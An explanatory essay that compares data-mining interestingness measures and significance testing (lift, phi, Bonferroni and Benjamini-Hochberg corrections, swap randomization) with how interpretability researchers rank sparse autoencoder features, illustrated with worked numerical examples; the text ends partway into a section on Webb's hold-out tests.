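# Interestingness measures from data mining and the judging of interpretability findings

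## Why data mining and interpretability both have to rank their findings

Data mining is the automatic search of large data sets for patterns that nobody specified in advance. It tends to find far more patterns than a person can read, so since the early 1990s data miners have worked on *interestingness measures*, functions that score each pattern so that a person can rank or filter them and focus on a few. Interpretability research, which tries to explain how neural networks work internally, has much the same problem. Its tools divide a language model into tens of thousands of parts, sometimes millions, and researchers have to choose which ones to study and publish. So far they have mostly chosen by looking at the parts and using their own judgment.

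### Shopping baskets and association rules

The standard example comes from supermarkets. Bar-code scanners gave retailers a record of what each customer bought, and Agrawal, Imielinski and Swami (1993), in *Mining Association Rules between Sets of Items in Large Databases*, proposed a way to search those records. Each record, or transaction, is the set of items in one purchase. An itemset is any set of items, such as bread and butter. An association rule has the form "if A is present, C tends to be present", where A and C are itemsets with no item in common. The paper's example is the rule that 90% of transactions with bread and butter also include milk.

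Two numbers go with every rule. Support is the share of all records that contain both A and C. Confidence is the share of the records with A that also contain C:

support(A → C) = P(A and C)

confidence(A → C) = P(A and C) / P(A)

Suppose a shop has 1,000 baskets, of which 100 contain bread and butter, and 90 of those 100 also contain milk. The rule "if bread and butter, then milk" has a support of 9% and a confidence of 90%. Confidence depends on the rule's direction, so if 450 baskets contain milk, the reverse rule "if milk, then bread and butter" has the same support but a confidence of only 90/450, or 20%. Support and confidence don't account for how common milk is across all baskets, but other measures, such as lift, are designed to.

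Agrawal and Srikant (1994), in *Fast Algorithms for Mining Association Rules*, defined the task as finding *all* rules whose support and confidence exceed minimums the user sets. A shop with m products has 2^m possible itemsets, and m can easily exceed 1,000, so counting every itemset is impractical. Their algorithm, Apriori, uses the fact that an itemset cannot be frequent unless all its subsets are. It counts single items first, then builds candidate pairs only from the frequent items, candidate triples only from the frequent pairs, and so on.

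This makes the search feasible, but the output can still be long. A frequent itemset of k items yields 2^k − 2 rules, one for each way of dividing it into an "if" part and a "then" part, and a shop with ten products has 57,002 possible rules. Carvalho, Freitas and Ebecken (2005), in *Evaluating the Correlation Between Objective Rule Interestingness Measures and Real Human Interest*, ran five algorithms on eight data sets to find classification rules, in which C is a category such as a medical outcome. They got between 232 and 20,253 rules from each data set. They judged it infeasible to show an expert that many, so they showed nine per data set. Freitas (2006), in *Are We Really Discovering “Interesting” Knowledge From Data?*, cites an earlier project with 29,050 rules, of which the user considered 220, less than 1%, interesting or unexpected.

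Agrawal and Srikant did not address which rules are interesting, saying only that a complete system would need a human in the loop. Others have since proposed many scoring functions, and the review *Selection and aggregation of interestingness measures* counts more than 70 well-known ones.

### Neurons, features and labels

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, the model represents every token as a long list of numbers called activations. A neuron is a single computational unit within a layer that outputs one number for each token.

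Researchers first tried to interpret networks one neuron at a time, but some neurons seemed to respond to several unrelated things. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* describes the most famous one, a neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts to represent than neurons spreads those concepts over shared neurons. On that view, the units worth interpreting are directions in the space of activations, which researchers first have to find.

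The usual tool for finding them is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network that researchers train to rewrite the first network's activations as a combination of a few directions from a long dictionary. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, give the definition. For a list x of n activations,

f(x) = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f(x) + b_dec

Here f(x) has M entries, with M much larger than n, and the function σ sets most of them to zero. Each column of the matrix W_dec is one direction in the dictionary, and the matching entry of f(x) is how strongly that direction is active on the token. Training minimizes the squared error between x and its reconstruction x̂, plus a penalty proportional to the number of non-zero entries in f(x). The trained dictionary can rebuild each token's activations fairly well from a few directions.

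"Feature" here means any direction or unit, including a single neuron, that a researcher treats as one thing to interpret. A feature "fires" on a token when it is active there. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope* page for the public describes a feature as a detector for a specific concept. For example, the phrase "I like cats" sets off the feature for words related to cats. McDougall and colleagues more carefully call the learned directions "latents", to distinguish them from the concepts that may make up the model's representations. The training objective does not guarantee that the latents match those concepts.

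An SAE's features come without labels. To label one, a researcher reads its top-activating examples, the passages on which it fires most strongly, and writes a short description of what they have in common. For large dictionaries, a language model writes the labels. In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Jiang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), the labelling model receives ten random phrases on which the feature fires and ten on which it does not, and describes what is present in the first ten.

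The SAE that Jiang and colleagues used has 65,536 features, and they found existing labels for 61,521 of them. At two minutes per label, one person would need about 2,050 hours to check them all, roughly a year of full-time work. This dictionary covers only one layer of one model. McDougall and colleagues released dictionaries of about 16,000 to one million features for Google's Gemma 3 models, and the smaller sizes are available for every layer.

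Interpretability tools have begun to include ranking as a separate step. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) presents a tool with a table in which users rank and filter features to find those worth analyzing. *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026), which concerns models that control robots, treats choosing behaviourally meaningful features as a separate problem from training the sparse autoencoder. It compares three ways of ranking features against random selection.

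Some researchers now think the field gave up on neurons too early. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) found in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* that most neurons in one open model have either a single computational role or one that overwhelmingly dominates. Shone and Dunlap (2026) note in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* that most current tools still rely on learned features, directions or descriptions in natural language. The ranking problem is much the same with either approach, since even a small language model has hundreds of thousands of neurons.

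### How the two fields correspond

The vocabulary of association rules carries over to features with little change.

| Data mining | Interpretability |
|---|---|
| Record | A token or a document |
| Item | "The feature fires" or "the concept is present" |
| Rule "if A, then C" | "When the feature fires, the concept is present" |
| Support | Share of all tokens on which the feature fires and the concept is present |
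| Confidence | Share of the feature's firings on which the concept is present |

Suppose a feature labeled "cats" fires on 2,000 tokens in a text of one million, and 1,800 of those 2,000 lie in passages about cats. The rule "when the feature fires, the passage is about cats" then has a support of 0.18% and a confidence of 90%. If 6,000 tokens in all lie in passages about cats, the reverse rule, "when the passage is about cats, the feature fires", has a confidence of only 30%. A one-word label can lead readers to believe both rules. Top-activating examples are evidence for only the first, because the feature fired in all of them, and they cover only its strongest firings.

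Some researchers have already combined data mining with interpretability. Jiang and colleagues record whether each feature is present in each document and then compute how often every pair of features occurs together, which amounts to mining itemsets of size two. They filter for "interesting" correlations, meaning pairs that often occur together although their labels have little to do with each other, and a person then decides which of these pairs are relevant. *On GNN explanability with activation rules* (2024) mines rules directly from the activations of graph neural networks, which take networks of linked points as input. It scores each rule by how much it adds to a model of background knowledge, relative to the length of its description.

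The correspondence is only partial. Apriori returns the same complete list of itemsets whenever it is run on the same records with the same thresholds, but training can produce a different set of features if the dictionary size, sparsity penalty or random starting point changes. The concept side of the rule is also open-ended, because the person or model that labels a feature makes up the concept after seeing the examples, whereas a shop fixes its list of products before the search begins. Finally, a feature fires more or less strongly, so treating it as an item requires picking a threshold and discarding the rest of the information about its strength.

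### Nine meanings of "interesting"

Data miners have used "interesting" for several different qualities. Geng and Hamilton (2006) surveyed the field in *Interestingness measures for data mining*. Course notes from the University of Regina, which closely follow the survey, define nine criteria in three groups.

| Criterion | A pattern meets it if | Group |
|---|---|---|
| Conciseness | it has few conditions | Objective |
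| Generality | it covers a large share of the records | Objective |
| Reliability | it holds in a high share of the cases to which it applies | Objective |
| Peculiarity | it lies far from the other discovered patterns | Objective |
| Diversity | its elements differ strongly from one another | Objective |
| Novelty | the person did not know it and could not infer it from known patterns | Subjective |
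| Surprisingness | it contradicts what the person knows or expects | Subjective |
| Utility | using it helps the person reach a goal | Semantic |
| Actionability | it supports a decision about what to do | Semantic |

Support measures generality, and confidence measures reliability. Objective measures can be computed from the pattern and the data alone. Subjective measures also require an account of what the user believes, and semantic measures require an account of what the user wants. Some researchers treat semantic measures as a type of subjective measure because both depend on the user's own knowledge.

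Interpretability uses both objective and subjective measures. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) ranks each feature by its average activation on the 50 image patches where it fires most strongly, and keeps the top 100. This measure is objective because anyone with the same network and images would get the same list.

The neuron that responds to both cat faces and car fronts is famous because of its surprisingness. It contradicted the expectation that each neuron responds to only one kind of thing, and a reader without that expectation would have found it less interesting.

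An example of utility comes from *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, where Shone and Dunlap (2026) selected neurons to detect harmful text. These neurons generally did better than keyword or similarity search, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. The value of such a neuron depends on whether one needs a detector and already has labelled examples.

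### Accurate, clear and dull

Carvalho and colleagues use the classic rule "if the patient is pregnant, then the patient is female" to show why the objective criteria are not enough. The rule has nearly perfect confidence and is short and easy to understand, but it is worthless as a discovery because everybody already knew it. Freitas mentions real cases from census data, where a search returned the rules that five-year-olds don't work and that men don't give birth.

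A feature that fires only on the word "the" can have a perfectly accurate label and still be uninteresting. *Interestingness First Classifiers* (2025) argues that interpretability is necessary for a feature to be interesting but not sufficient, since unexpectedness and its implications also matter. A finding doesn't need high accuracy to be interesting. Freitas cites rules with a confidence of only 40–60% that senior doctors considered novel, and more accurate than what some junior doctors knew.

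A score computed from the data alone will therefore miss part of what people mean by "interesting", but adding a person's judgment has its own risks. In *A survey of interestingness measures for knowledge discovery*, McGarry (2005) warns that an unexpected pattern may be only noise or outliers. McGarry also retells data mining's favourite success story, in which Wal-Mart discovered that customers who buy nappies tend to buy beer, but notes that it may be apocryphal. People repeat this story and not the rule that nappies go with baby food, which would be far better supported.

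Data miners know from experience that a large enough search finds strong-looking patterns by chance, and that many of the top-ranked patterns restate one another. People also favour what is new to them over what is well supported, and they may report appealing cases without saying how they picked them. Interpretability researchers work under similar conditions. After its objective ranking, the aircraft study selects eight features for its main experiments because they are "visually interpretable" and varied. It states this openly, and the purpose is to test several different kinds of visual cue, but the choice still depends on what looked clear to the people choosing.

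Judging which features are interesting resembles ranking patterns, but only evidence can show whether researchers' judgments have the same faults. Researchers can switch a feature off and see how the network's output changes, a check that is impossible with records of past purchases.

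## Objective measures of the strength of an association

A rule can have high confidence even when its two sides are unrelated. The textbook chapter *Association Analysis* gives the example of 1,000 people, of whom 200 drink tea, 800 drink coffee and 150 drink both. The rule "if tea, then coffee" has a confidence of 75%, but 80% of everyone in the group drinks coffee, so tea drinkers are slightly less likely than average to drink it. Measures of association correct for this by comparing how often two things occur together with how often they would if they were independent. There are many ways to make this comparison, and they can rank the same patterns in opposite orders.

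### Six measures from one table

The common measures of association between a feature and a concept are all computed from four counts. Suppose a text has N tokens, the feature fires on F of them, and the concept is present on K of them.

| | Concept present | Concept absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature fires | f11 | f10 | F |
| Feature does not fire | f01 | f00 | N − F |
| Total | K | N − K | N |

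Six measures built from this table are:

lift = N·f11 / (F·K)

leverage = f11/N − F·K/N²

phi = (f11·f00 − f10·f01) / √(F·K·(N − F)·(N − K))

Jaccard = f11 / (F + K − f11)

odds ratio = (f11·f00) / (f10·f01)

NPMI = ln(lift) / −ln(f11/N)

Lift, also called enrichment, is the confidence of the rule "when the feature fires, the concept is present" divided by the concept's overall frequency. It equals 1 when the feature and the concept are independent. Leverage, which Piatetsky-Shapiro introduced in 1991, is the share of tokens where the feature fires and the concept is present, minus the share expected under independence. Lift is the ratio of the same two shares. Phi is the ordinary correlation coefficient applied to two yes-or-no variables and runs from −1 to 1.

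The Jaccard coefficient is the number of tokens where the feature fires and the concept is present, divided by the number where at least one of the two is true. The odds ratio divides the odds that the feature fires on a concept token by the odds that it fires on a token without the concept. Normalized pointwise mutual information (NPMI) divides the logarithm of lift by the largest value that logarithm could take for the same number of joint occurrences. It also runs from −1 to 1.

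### Three features in different orders

In a hypothetical text of 10,000 tokens, a concept is present on 100. Feature A fires 200 times, 80 of them on the concept. Feature B fires twice, both times on the concept. Feature C fires 5,000 times, 95 of them on the concept.

| Measure | A | B | C | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support | 0.0080 | 0.0002 | 0.0095 | C, A, B |
| Confidence | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.019 | B, A, C |
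| Lift | 40 | 100 | 1.9 | B, A, C |
| Leverage | 0.0078 | 0.0002 | 0.0045 | A, C, B |
| Phi | 0.56 | 0.14 | 0.09 | A, B, C |
| Jaccard | 0.364 | 0.020 | 0.019 | A, B, C |
| Odds ratio | 326 | infinite | 19.3 | B, A, C |
| NPMI | 0.76 | 0.54 | 0.14 | A, B, C |

C has the highest support because it fires on half of all tokens, including nearly all of the concept's. A feature that fired on half the tokens at random would catch about 50 of the concept's 100 tokens. Support has no term for F, so C's 4,905 firings elsewhere do not lower its support.

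B has the highest lift. Lift is confidence divided by the concept's frequency, so for a single concept, ranking features by lift is the same as ranking them by confidence. B's confidence is 100%, which gives it the highest lift any feature can have for this concept, N/K = 100. However, B fires on only two tokens. One more firing, on a token without the concept, would cut its lift to 67 and its odds ratio from infinity to 202, which is below A's.

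A has the highest phi because phi depends on the association in both directions. When the association is positive, phi is the geometric mean of two differences:

- how much more likely the concept is when the feature fires than when it doesn't (0.398 for A, 0.990 for B, 0.018 for C)
- how much more likely the feature is to fire when the concept is present than when it is absent (0.788 for A, 0.020 for B, 0.455 for C)

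Phi is low if either difference is close to zero. B's phi is low because B misses 98 of the 100 concept tokens, and C's is low because the concept is hardly more likely to be present when C fires.

Leverage also ranks A first but reverses the order of B and C. It depends on the number of joint occurrences beyond the number expected under independence. That surplus is 78 for A, 45 for C and just under 2 for B.

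### Properties of the measures

Data miners have tried to choose between measures by listing properties that a good one should have. Piatetsky-Shapiro proposed three principles, which Freitas, in *On Rule Interestingness Measures*, restates in terms of counts:

1. The measure is zero when the two sides are independent, that is, when f11 = F·K/N.
2. It rises with f11 when everything else stays fixed.
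3. It falls as F or K rises when everything else stays fixed.

Shaikh, McNicholas and colleagues (2013), in *Standardizing Interestingness Measures for Association Rules*, point out that the first principle can use any known constant in place of zero, so lift and the odds ratio satisfy it because they equal 1 under independence. All six measures satisfy the second and third principles, and all but Jaccard satisfy the first. Two independent items that each appear in 900 of 1,000 records would appear together in 810, giving a Jaccard coefficient of 0.82. If they appear together in only 800, the coefficient is still 0.80, which looks like a strong association even though the items appear together less often than independent items would. Support fails the first and third principles, as does confidence, which doesn't depend on K.

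Tan, Kumar and Srivastava (2004), in *Selecting the right objective measure for association analysis*, added properties that are not always desirable but help distinguish measures. Each property concerns whether a measure's value stays the same after a particular operation on the table.

A measure is symmetric if swapping the feature and the concept leaves its value unchanged. All six measures are symmetric, unlike confidence. A high phi or lift therefore cannot show whether the concept is present whenever the feature fires, or the feature fires whenever the concept is present. Freitas considers symmetry a defect when a rule is meant to predict in only one direction, and people usually read a feature's label in one direction.

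A measure is invariant under scaling if multiplying a row or column by a constant leaves its value unchanged. Of the six, only the odds ratio has this property. The property matters when a researcher tests features on a balanced sample, say the 100 concept tokens and 100 of the others. If the features fire at the same rates on each kind of token as before, A's confidence rises from 40% to 99% and its phi from 0.56 to 0.80, while its odds ratio stays at 326. Balancing the sample can also change how phi ranks the features. C's phi rises from 0.09 to 0.51 and B's falls from 0.14 to 0.10, so C overtakes B although neither feature has changed.

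A measure is invariant under inversion if its value stays the same when presence and absence are swapped for both items. *Association Analysis* compares a pair of words that occur together in 880 of 1,000 documents with a pair that occur together in 20, whose contingency table is the inversion of the first. Phi is 0.232 for both pairs. Leverage is also invariant, because its formula reduces to (f11·f00 − f10·f01)/N². The chapter's prose lists leverage among the measures that change, but its table of properties correctly marks it as invariant. The chapter advises against invariant measures for data like text, where the absence of both words from a document means much less than the presence of both.

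A measure is null-invariant if adding records that contain neither item leaves its value unchanged. The chapter's example is the link between the words "data" and "mining", which should not depend on whether the collection also includes articles about ice fishing. Suppose the example above had another 90,000 tokens, on which A never fires and the concept never occurs. A's lift would rise from 40 to 400 and its odds ratio from 326 to 3,326. Its Jaccard coefficient would stay at 0.364, and its phi would barely change, from 0.560 to 0.565. Lifts from two collections of text are therefore not comparable unless the concept is about equally common in both.

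| Measure | Fixed value at independence | Scaling invariant | Inversion invariant | Null invariant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lift | Yes (1) | No | No | No |
| Leverage | Yes (0) | No | Yes | No |
| Phi | Yes (0) | No | Yes | No |
| Jaccard | No | No | No | Yes |
| Odds ratio | Yes (1) | Yes | Yes | No |
| NPMI | Yes (0) | No | No | No |

No row has "yes" in both the first and last columns because no useful measure can have both properties. If the other three counts are above zero, setting f00 to f10·f01/f11 makes the two sides independent. A null-invariant measure ignores f00, so if it had a fixed value at independence, it would have that same value for every table in which those three counts are above zero, and would be useless.

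### The comparison of 21 measures

Tan, Kumar and Srivastava compared 21 measures from statistics, social science, machine learning and data mining, and concluded that each is useful for some applications and not for others. The measures have little in common. In the table of their properties in *Introduction to Data Mining* (Tan, Steinbach and Kumar, 2004), eleven satisfy all three of Piatetsky-Shapiro's principles, three are scaling invariant and three are null invariant.

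*Association Analysis* ranks ten example tables of about 10,000 records each by 17 measures. In one table, item A occurs 2,544 times, item B 65 times, and both together 61 times. This table ranks first by lift and last by phi. In another, A occurs 8,206 times, B 8,547 times, and both together 8,123 times. That table ranks first by phi and sixth by lift.

This happens because lift cannot exceed N divided by the larger of F and K, so its ceiling is lower for common items. The table with 8,123 joint occurrences has a lift of 1.16, just under its ceiling of 1.17. The table with the highest lift, 3.7, is also close to its ceiling, which is 3.9. Two items that always occur together have a phi of 1 however common they are, but their lift is 10 if each appears in 10% of records and 1.11 if each appears in 90%.

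### The rare-item fault of lift

Suppose a feature catches every occurrence of a concept, so that f11 = K. Then

lift = N·K / (F·K) = N/F

When a feature fires on every occurrence of a concept, their lift does not depend on how often the concept occurs. In a text of 10,000 tokens, a feature that fires on 200 tokens has a lift of 50 for a concept that occurs 150 times, always where the feature fires. It also has a lift of 50 for a concept that occurs only once, on one of those 200 tokens, although a single match is almost no evidence of an association. If 100 features are active on that token, all 100 fire on every occurrence of the concept, and the one that fires least often elsewhere gets the highest lift. A feature and a concept that each occur once, on the same token, have a lift of 10,000, the number of tokens in the text.

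*New probabilistic interest measures for association rules* (2008) compares the lift of rules from grocery data and from simulated data. The extremely high values came from very rare items that had occurred together once by chance. After filtering by minimum support, the rules with the highest lift always had support close to the minimum, so a small change in the minimum changes which rules rank highest. An October 2026 experiment that ranked SAE features by enrichment had the same problem.

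Lift satisfies all three of Piatetsky-Shapiro's principles, so they don't rule this out. Freitas cites a fourth principle, from Major and Mangano, that does. It requires a measure to rise with the number of firings when confidence is fixed at a level above the concept's base rate. A feature that fires 50 times, always on the concept, has the same lift as B, 100. But phi is 0.71 for that feature and 0.14 for B, and its leverage is 25 times as high as B's. The odds ratio usually satisfies the fourth principle but doesn't here, because it is infinite for any feature that fires only on the concept.

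Even this principle is open to dispute. The University of Regina notes list five further properties, from Lenca and colleagues, and one is that a measure should be constant for rules with no counterexample. Such a measure would give B the same score as the feature with 50 correct firings, which the fourth principle forbids. The disagreement is over whether the amount of evidence for a rule should affect its score when the rule has never failed.

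A common remedy is to adjust the confidence of rules that rest on few cases. The Laplace correction replaces f11/F with (f11 + 1)/(F + 2), but this does not help much here, as B still scores 0.75 against 0.40 for A. The correction in effect adds two imaginary firings, one of them on the concept, and a rate of one in two is far too high for a concept with a base rate of 1%. Adding ten imaginary firings at the base rate works better, as it lowers B's confidence to 0.175 and A's only to 0.38. The number ten is arbitrary, and a larger number would penalize rare features more.

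No formula can extract more information from two tokens than they contain. SMU's *A Comparison of Commonly Used Interest Measures for Association Rules* states that probability estimates are very poor for rarely observed itemsets, and that this affects every measure it lists. Freitas similarly notes that a rule covering few cases may be a true exception or only noise, and the data alone seldom show which. Searching thousands of features makes it more likely that some will show a strong association by chance.

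### Always-on features

Ranking features by raw firing frequency avoids favoring rare ones, but it puts a feature that fires on every token first, even though knowing that it fired reveals nothing about the token. Support has nearly the same fault. Such a feature fires on all K occurrences of a concept, so it has the highest possible support, K/N, for every concept. Its lift is 1 and its leverage is 0, which correctly indicate no association. Its phi is 0/0, so the value has to be set by convention.

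*Association Analysis* shows the same problem in census data with 49,046 records and 2,113 yes-or-no variables. Of these, 1,735 are true of fewer than 1% of the records and 20 are true of more than 90%. With a minimum support of 0.05%, the search returned 18,847 frequent pairs involving the rarest or the most common variables, and 93% of them joined a rare variable to a common one. The strongest correlation among these mixed pairs was 0.029. Such pairs pass the support threshold because the common variable is true of nearly every record, including those where the rare one is true. Always-on features would produce the same kind of pair with every rare concept.

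The chapter's remedy is h-confidence, the smaller of the confidences in the two directions. It is 0.40 for A, 0.02 for B and 0.019 for C, so a threshold of 0.1 would keep only A. Xiong, Tan and Kumar use this kind of filter in *Hyperclique Pattern Discovery* because a support threshold tends to miss interesting patterns with low support and let through many poorly correlated pairs.

### Choosing a measure is a judgment about what matters

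The formulas are objective, but choosing among them requires a view about which errors are worse, and that depends on what the feature is for. A, which has the highest phi of the three features, is the best candidate for a feature that stands for the concept as a whole, although 60% of its firings are on something else. Someone who wants a safe inference from each firing should prefer B, if it still fires only on the concept when tested on more text. Someone who wants a first filter that misses as little as possible might prefer C, which catches 95% of the concept and still removes half the text.

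The measures also score a feature only against a concept that someone has already chosen. Suppose the concept is "animals" and both of B's firings are on the word "axolotl", which occurs nowhere else in the text. B scores poorly for "animals" because that label is too broad, but for the concept "axolotl" its phi and Jaccard coefficient are both 1. However, someone who chooses the concept after seeing the firings can always find a description that fits two tokens perfectly, so a high phi does not guard against a spurious finding if the concept was fitted to the feature.

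One reply is that the choice matters less in practice than these examples suggest. Tan and Kumar (2000), in *Interestingness Measures for Association Patterns*, found that many measures behave much like the correlation coefficient at the levels of support typical in practice. They also found that a support threshold removes mostly uncorrelated and negatively correlated patterns, so it does little harm. *Introduction to Data Mining* reports an experiment in which 10,000 random tables were ranked by each of the 21 measures. With no limit on support, 40% of the pairs of measures had a correlation above 0.85. With support between 0.5% and 50% this rose to 61%, and with support between 0.5% and 30% it rose to 76%. (The exact figures fit only if they include each measure's comparison with itself. Without those, they are about 37%, 60% and 75%.)

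The reply works well for the three features. A minimum support of 0.5% removes B, and all six measures then rank A above C. But the concept in that example is very common, present on 1% of all tokens. The same threshold would also remove the "cats" feature described earlier, which has a support of 0.18% and a confidence of 90%.

The threshold would remove most of the features in a large SAE dictionary. Suppose an SAE has 65,536 features, of which 100 are active on the average token. The firing frequencies of all the features then add up to 100, so at most 100/0.005 = 20,000 of them can fire on 0.5% of tokens or more. A feature's support cannot exceed its firing frequency, so the threshold would remove at least 69% of the dictionary, whichever concepts were tested. With one million features and the same number active, it would remove at least 98%.

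A minimum *number* of joint occurrences suits sparse features better than a minimum share, since researchers can usually run more text through the model. But the measures can still disagree when there is enough data to meet that minimum. For example, suppose a concept occurs on 1,000 of a million tokens. A broad feature fires 2,000 times, 800 of them on the concept, and a narrow one fires 50 times, always on the concept. Both have at least 50 joint occurrences, so neither association is likely to be due to chance. Yet lift is higher for the narrow feature (1,000 against 400), while phi is higher for the broad one (0.57 against 0.22).

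Standardization is the other way to make measures agree. It rescales the rows and columns of each table until all the totals are equal, and Tan, Kumar and Srivastava found that many measures then become consistent. Some agreement is guaranteed, because a two-by-two table with equal totals has only one number left that can vary, and the odds ratio determines it. Any measure that satisfies Piatetsky-Shapiro's second principle must therefore rank the standardized tables in the order of their odds ratios. For the three features, that order is B, A, C. Standardization changes phi from 0.56, 0.14 and 0.09 for A, B and C to 0.90, 1 and 0.63. The measures now agree, but they rank B first even though it fired only twice.

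Shaikh and colleagues standardize the measure and leave the table alone. They place each lift on a scale from the lowest to the highest value possible for items of that frequency:

standardized lift = (lift − minimum) / (maximum − minimum)

Their example is two rules that both have a lift of 1.95. In one, the "if" part occurs in half of all records, so lift cannot exceed 2 and the standardized value is 0.975. In the other, it occurs in a tenth of the records, so the maximum is 10 and the standardized value is 0.195. This correction is sensible for common items, whose lifts all lie close to 1. Shaikh and colleagues searched records of more than 340,000 Belgian road accidents for rules with a support of at least 30%, and those with a lift near 1 had standardized values ranging from 0 to 1.

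For sparse features, the correction can make the ranking worse. The minimum lift is usually close to zero, so standardized lift is roughly f11 divided by the smaller of F and K. With the lowest possible thresholds, B, which fired only twice, scores 1.0, C, which fires on half of all tokens, scores 0.95, and A comes last at 0.80. A feature gets close to its ceiling if it fires on nearly all of the concept's tokens or almost only on those tokens, and a feature that is always on reaches the ceiling for every concept.

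Tan, Kumar and Srivastava propose using experts' judgments to choose a measure. Their algorithm picks a small set of patterns, domain experts rank them by hand, and the measure that best fits the experts' ranking scores the rest. For an SAE, researchers would rank a few dozen features before a formula ranked the other 65,000. The formula could be no better than those first judgments. Carvalho and colleagues have tested how well such scores match what experts find interesting.

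## Chance findings and null models

A search through many patterns will turn up some that look strong by chance. Feature B in the example above fired on two of 10,000 tokens, and both were among the 100 tokens on which the concept was present. If its firings had landed at random, the probability of this would be (100/10,000) × (99/9,999), or about 0.0001. But in a dictionary of 32,768 features that each fire on two random tokens, about three would fire only on tokens where the concept was present.

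That probability is a p-value, the chance of a result at least as strong as the observed one if a null hypothesis is true. Here the null hypothesis is that the feature and the concept are independent. By convention, researchers call a result significant if its p-value is below 0.05, so a feature unrelated to the concept passes up to 5% of the time. Testing all 32,768 features would give about 1,638 false positives if none were related to the concept. Someone who scrolls through a dictionary looking for features that match a concept makes the same comparisons without computing p-values.

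### Correcting for the number of tests

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides 0.05 by the number of tests. For 32,768 features the threshold becomes about 0.0000015, which keeps the chance of any false positive among all the tests to at most 5%. B fails because its p-value is about 65 times the threshold. A feature that fired three times, always on the concept, would pass with a p-value of 0.00000097.

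The correction has to cover every comparison, though. Testing the same features against 100 concepts lowers the threshold by another factor of 100, and three firings are no longer enough. These p-values also assume that firings are independent, but three firings in one passage about cats are not, because neighbouring tokens tend to share a topic and activate the same features.

Hämäläinen and Webb (2017), in *A Tutorial on Statistically Sound Pattern Discovery*, call Bonferroni the least powerful of the methods that guard against even one false positive, meaning that it misses the most genuine patterns. In exploratory work, they note, researchers often prefer to control the false discovery rate (FDR), the expected share of false claims among those accepted. If a researcher accepts R claims and V of them are false,

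FDR = expected value of V / max(R, 1)

The usual way to control it is the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure:

1. Sort the m p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the k-th smallest with k·α/m, where α is the FDR one is willing to tolerate.
3. Find the largest k whose p-value is at or below its threshold, and accept the first k patterns.

Suppose there are ten tests, α is 0.05, and the six smallest p-values are as follows. The other four are all above 0.1.

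| k | p-value | Threshold k·α/m | Within threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.005 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.004 | 0.010 | Yes |
| 3 | 0.016 | 0.015 | No |
| 4 | 0.019 | 0.020 | Yes |
| 5 | 0.024 | 0.025 | Yes |
| 6 | 0.040 | 0.030 | No |

The largest k within its threshold is 5, so the procedure accepts five patterns, including the third. Bonferroni would accept two, and using no correction would accept six.

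The difference is much greater for a large dictionary. If 1,000 of 32,768 features pass, the largest p-value among them can be as high as 0.0015, a thousand times the Bonferroni threshold. However, up to 5% of accepted features, or about 50 of the 1,000, will be false on average. This guarantee requires the tests to be independent or positively dependent in certain ways. Some SAEs may violate this requirement because they allow only a fixed number of features to be active on each token, so their features compete. A stricter version by Benjamini and Yekutieli allows any dependence but divides the thresholds for m tests by about ln(m) + 0.58, which is 11 here.

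A weak association can pass a corrected test. Suppose a feature and a concept are each present on 10,000 of a million tokens. If they were independent, we would expect them to occur together on 100 tokens. If they occur together on 160, the p-value is well below the Bonferroni threshold, yet phi is only 0.006. With enough text, almost any slight dependence becomes significant, so a significance test can filter out chance findings but is a poor way to rank the rest.

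### Swap randomization

Independence is often the wrong null hypothesis, even for shopping baskets. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 baskets are large and contain each product with probability 50%, while the other 900 are small and contain each product with probability 2%. Within each group, customers choose each product independently of the others. Each product is in about 68 baskets, so independence predicts that any two will appear together in about 4.6. They actually appear together in about 25, only because some baskets are larger than others, and this gives every pair a lift of 5.5 and makes it significant.

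Gionis and colleagues proposed swap randomization in 2007 to deal with such cases. The data form a table with a row for each basket, a column for each product, and a 1 wherever a basket contains a product. The algorithm repeatedly finds two baskets that each contain a product the other lacks, such as bread in one and milk in the other, and swaps those products. After many swaps, the data set is random but has the same row sums (basket sizes) and column sums (product sales) as the original. In the example above, the large baskets stay large, so the randomized data also contain about 25 joint occurrences per pair, and the spurious associations no longer look significant.

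An analyst generates T such data sets, repeats the search in each, and computes

p = (1 + number of randomized data sets with a result at least as strong) / (1 + T)

*Multiple Hypothesis Testing in Pattern Discovery* (2009) defines p-values from randomized data to which the standard corrections apply directly, however many patterns are possible.

With T randomized data sets, the smallest p-value this formula can give is 1/(1 + T). De Bie (2010), in *Maximum entropy models and subjective interestingness*, considers this a serious drawback because precision matters most for small p-values. Reaching the Bonferroni threshold for 32,768 tests would take at least 655,359 randomized data sets. *Summarizing Data Succinctly with the Most Informative Itemsets* (2019) adds that no theory establishes how many swaps are enough, so people use rules of thumb such as one swap for every 1 in the table. De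 Bie instead proposes an explicit probability model, the maximum-entropy distribution that fits the same row and column sums.

A null model can preserve more than the row and column sums. The one in *ALICE and the Caterpillar* (Preti, De Francisci Morales and Riondato, 2025) also fixes how often products of each popularity occur in baskets of each size, so if rare products tend to be in large baskets, they still are after randomization. The algorithm does this by swapping only between baskets of equal size or products of equal popularity. Preti and colleagues found that this model marks different results as significant than the older model, which fixes only the sums. They conclude that users should choose a null model deliberately, since it represents what they already know or assume about how the data arose.

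The same issue affects pairs of features. Longer documents activate more features, so if documents vary in length, two unrelated features will occur in the same documents more often than expected under independence. Testing the pairs that Jiang and colleagues counted by document would require a null model that keeps document length fixed.

### Webb's tests

Webb developed two methods that make it practical to correct for multiple testing when the number of possible patterns is enormous. In the first, hold-out evaluation, the analyst divides the data in two, searches one part by any method, picks k patterns, and tests only those k on the other part. The correction then has to cover k tests instead of the whole search space. For 50 patterns and an overall significance level of 0.05, the Bonferroni threshold is 0.001.

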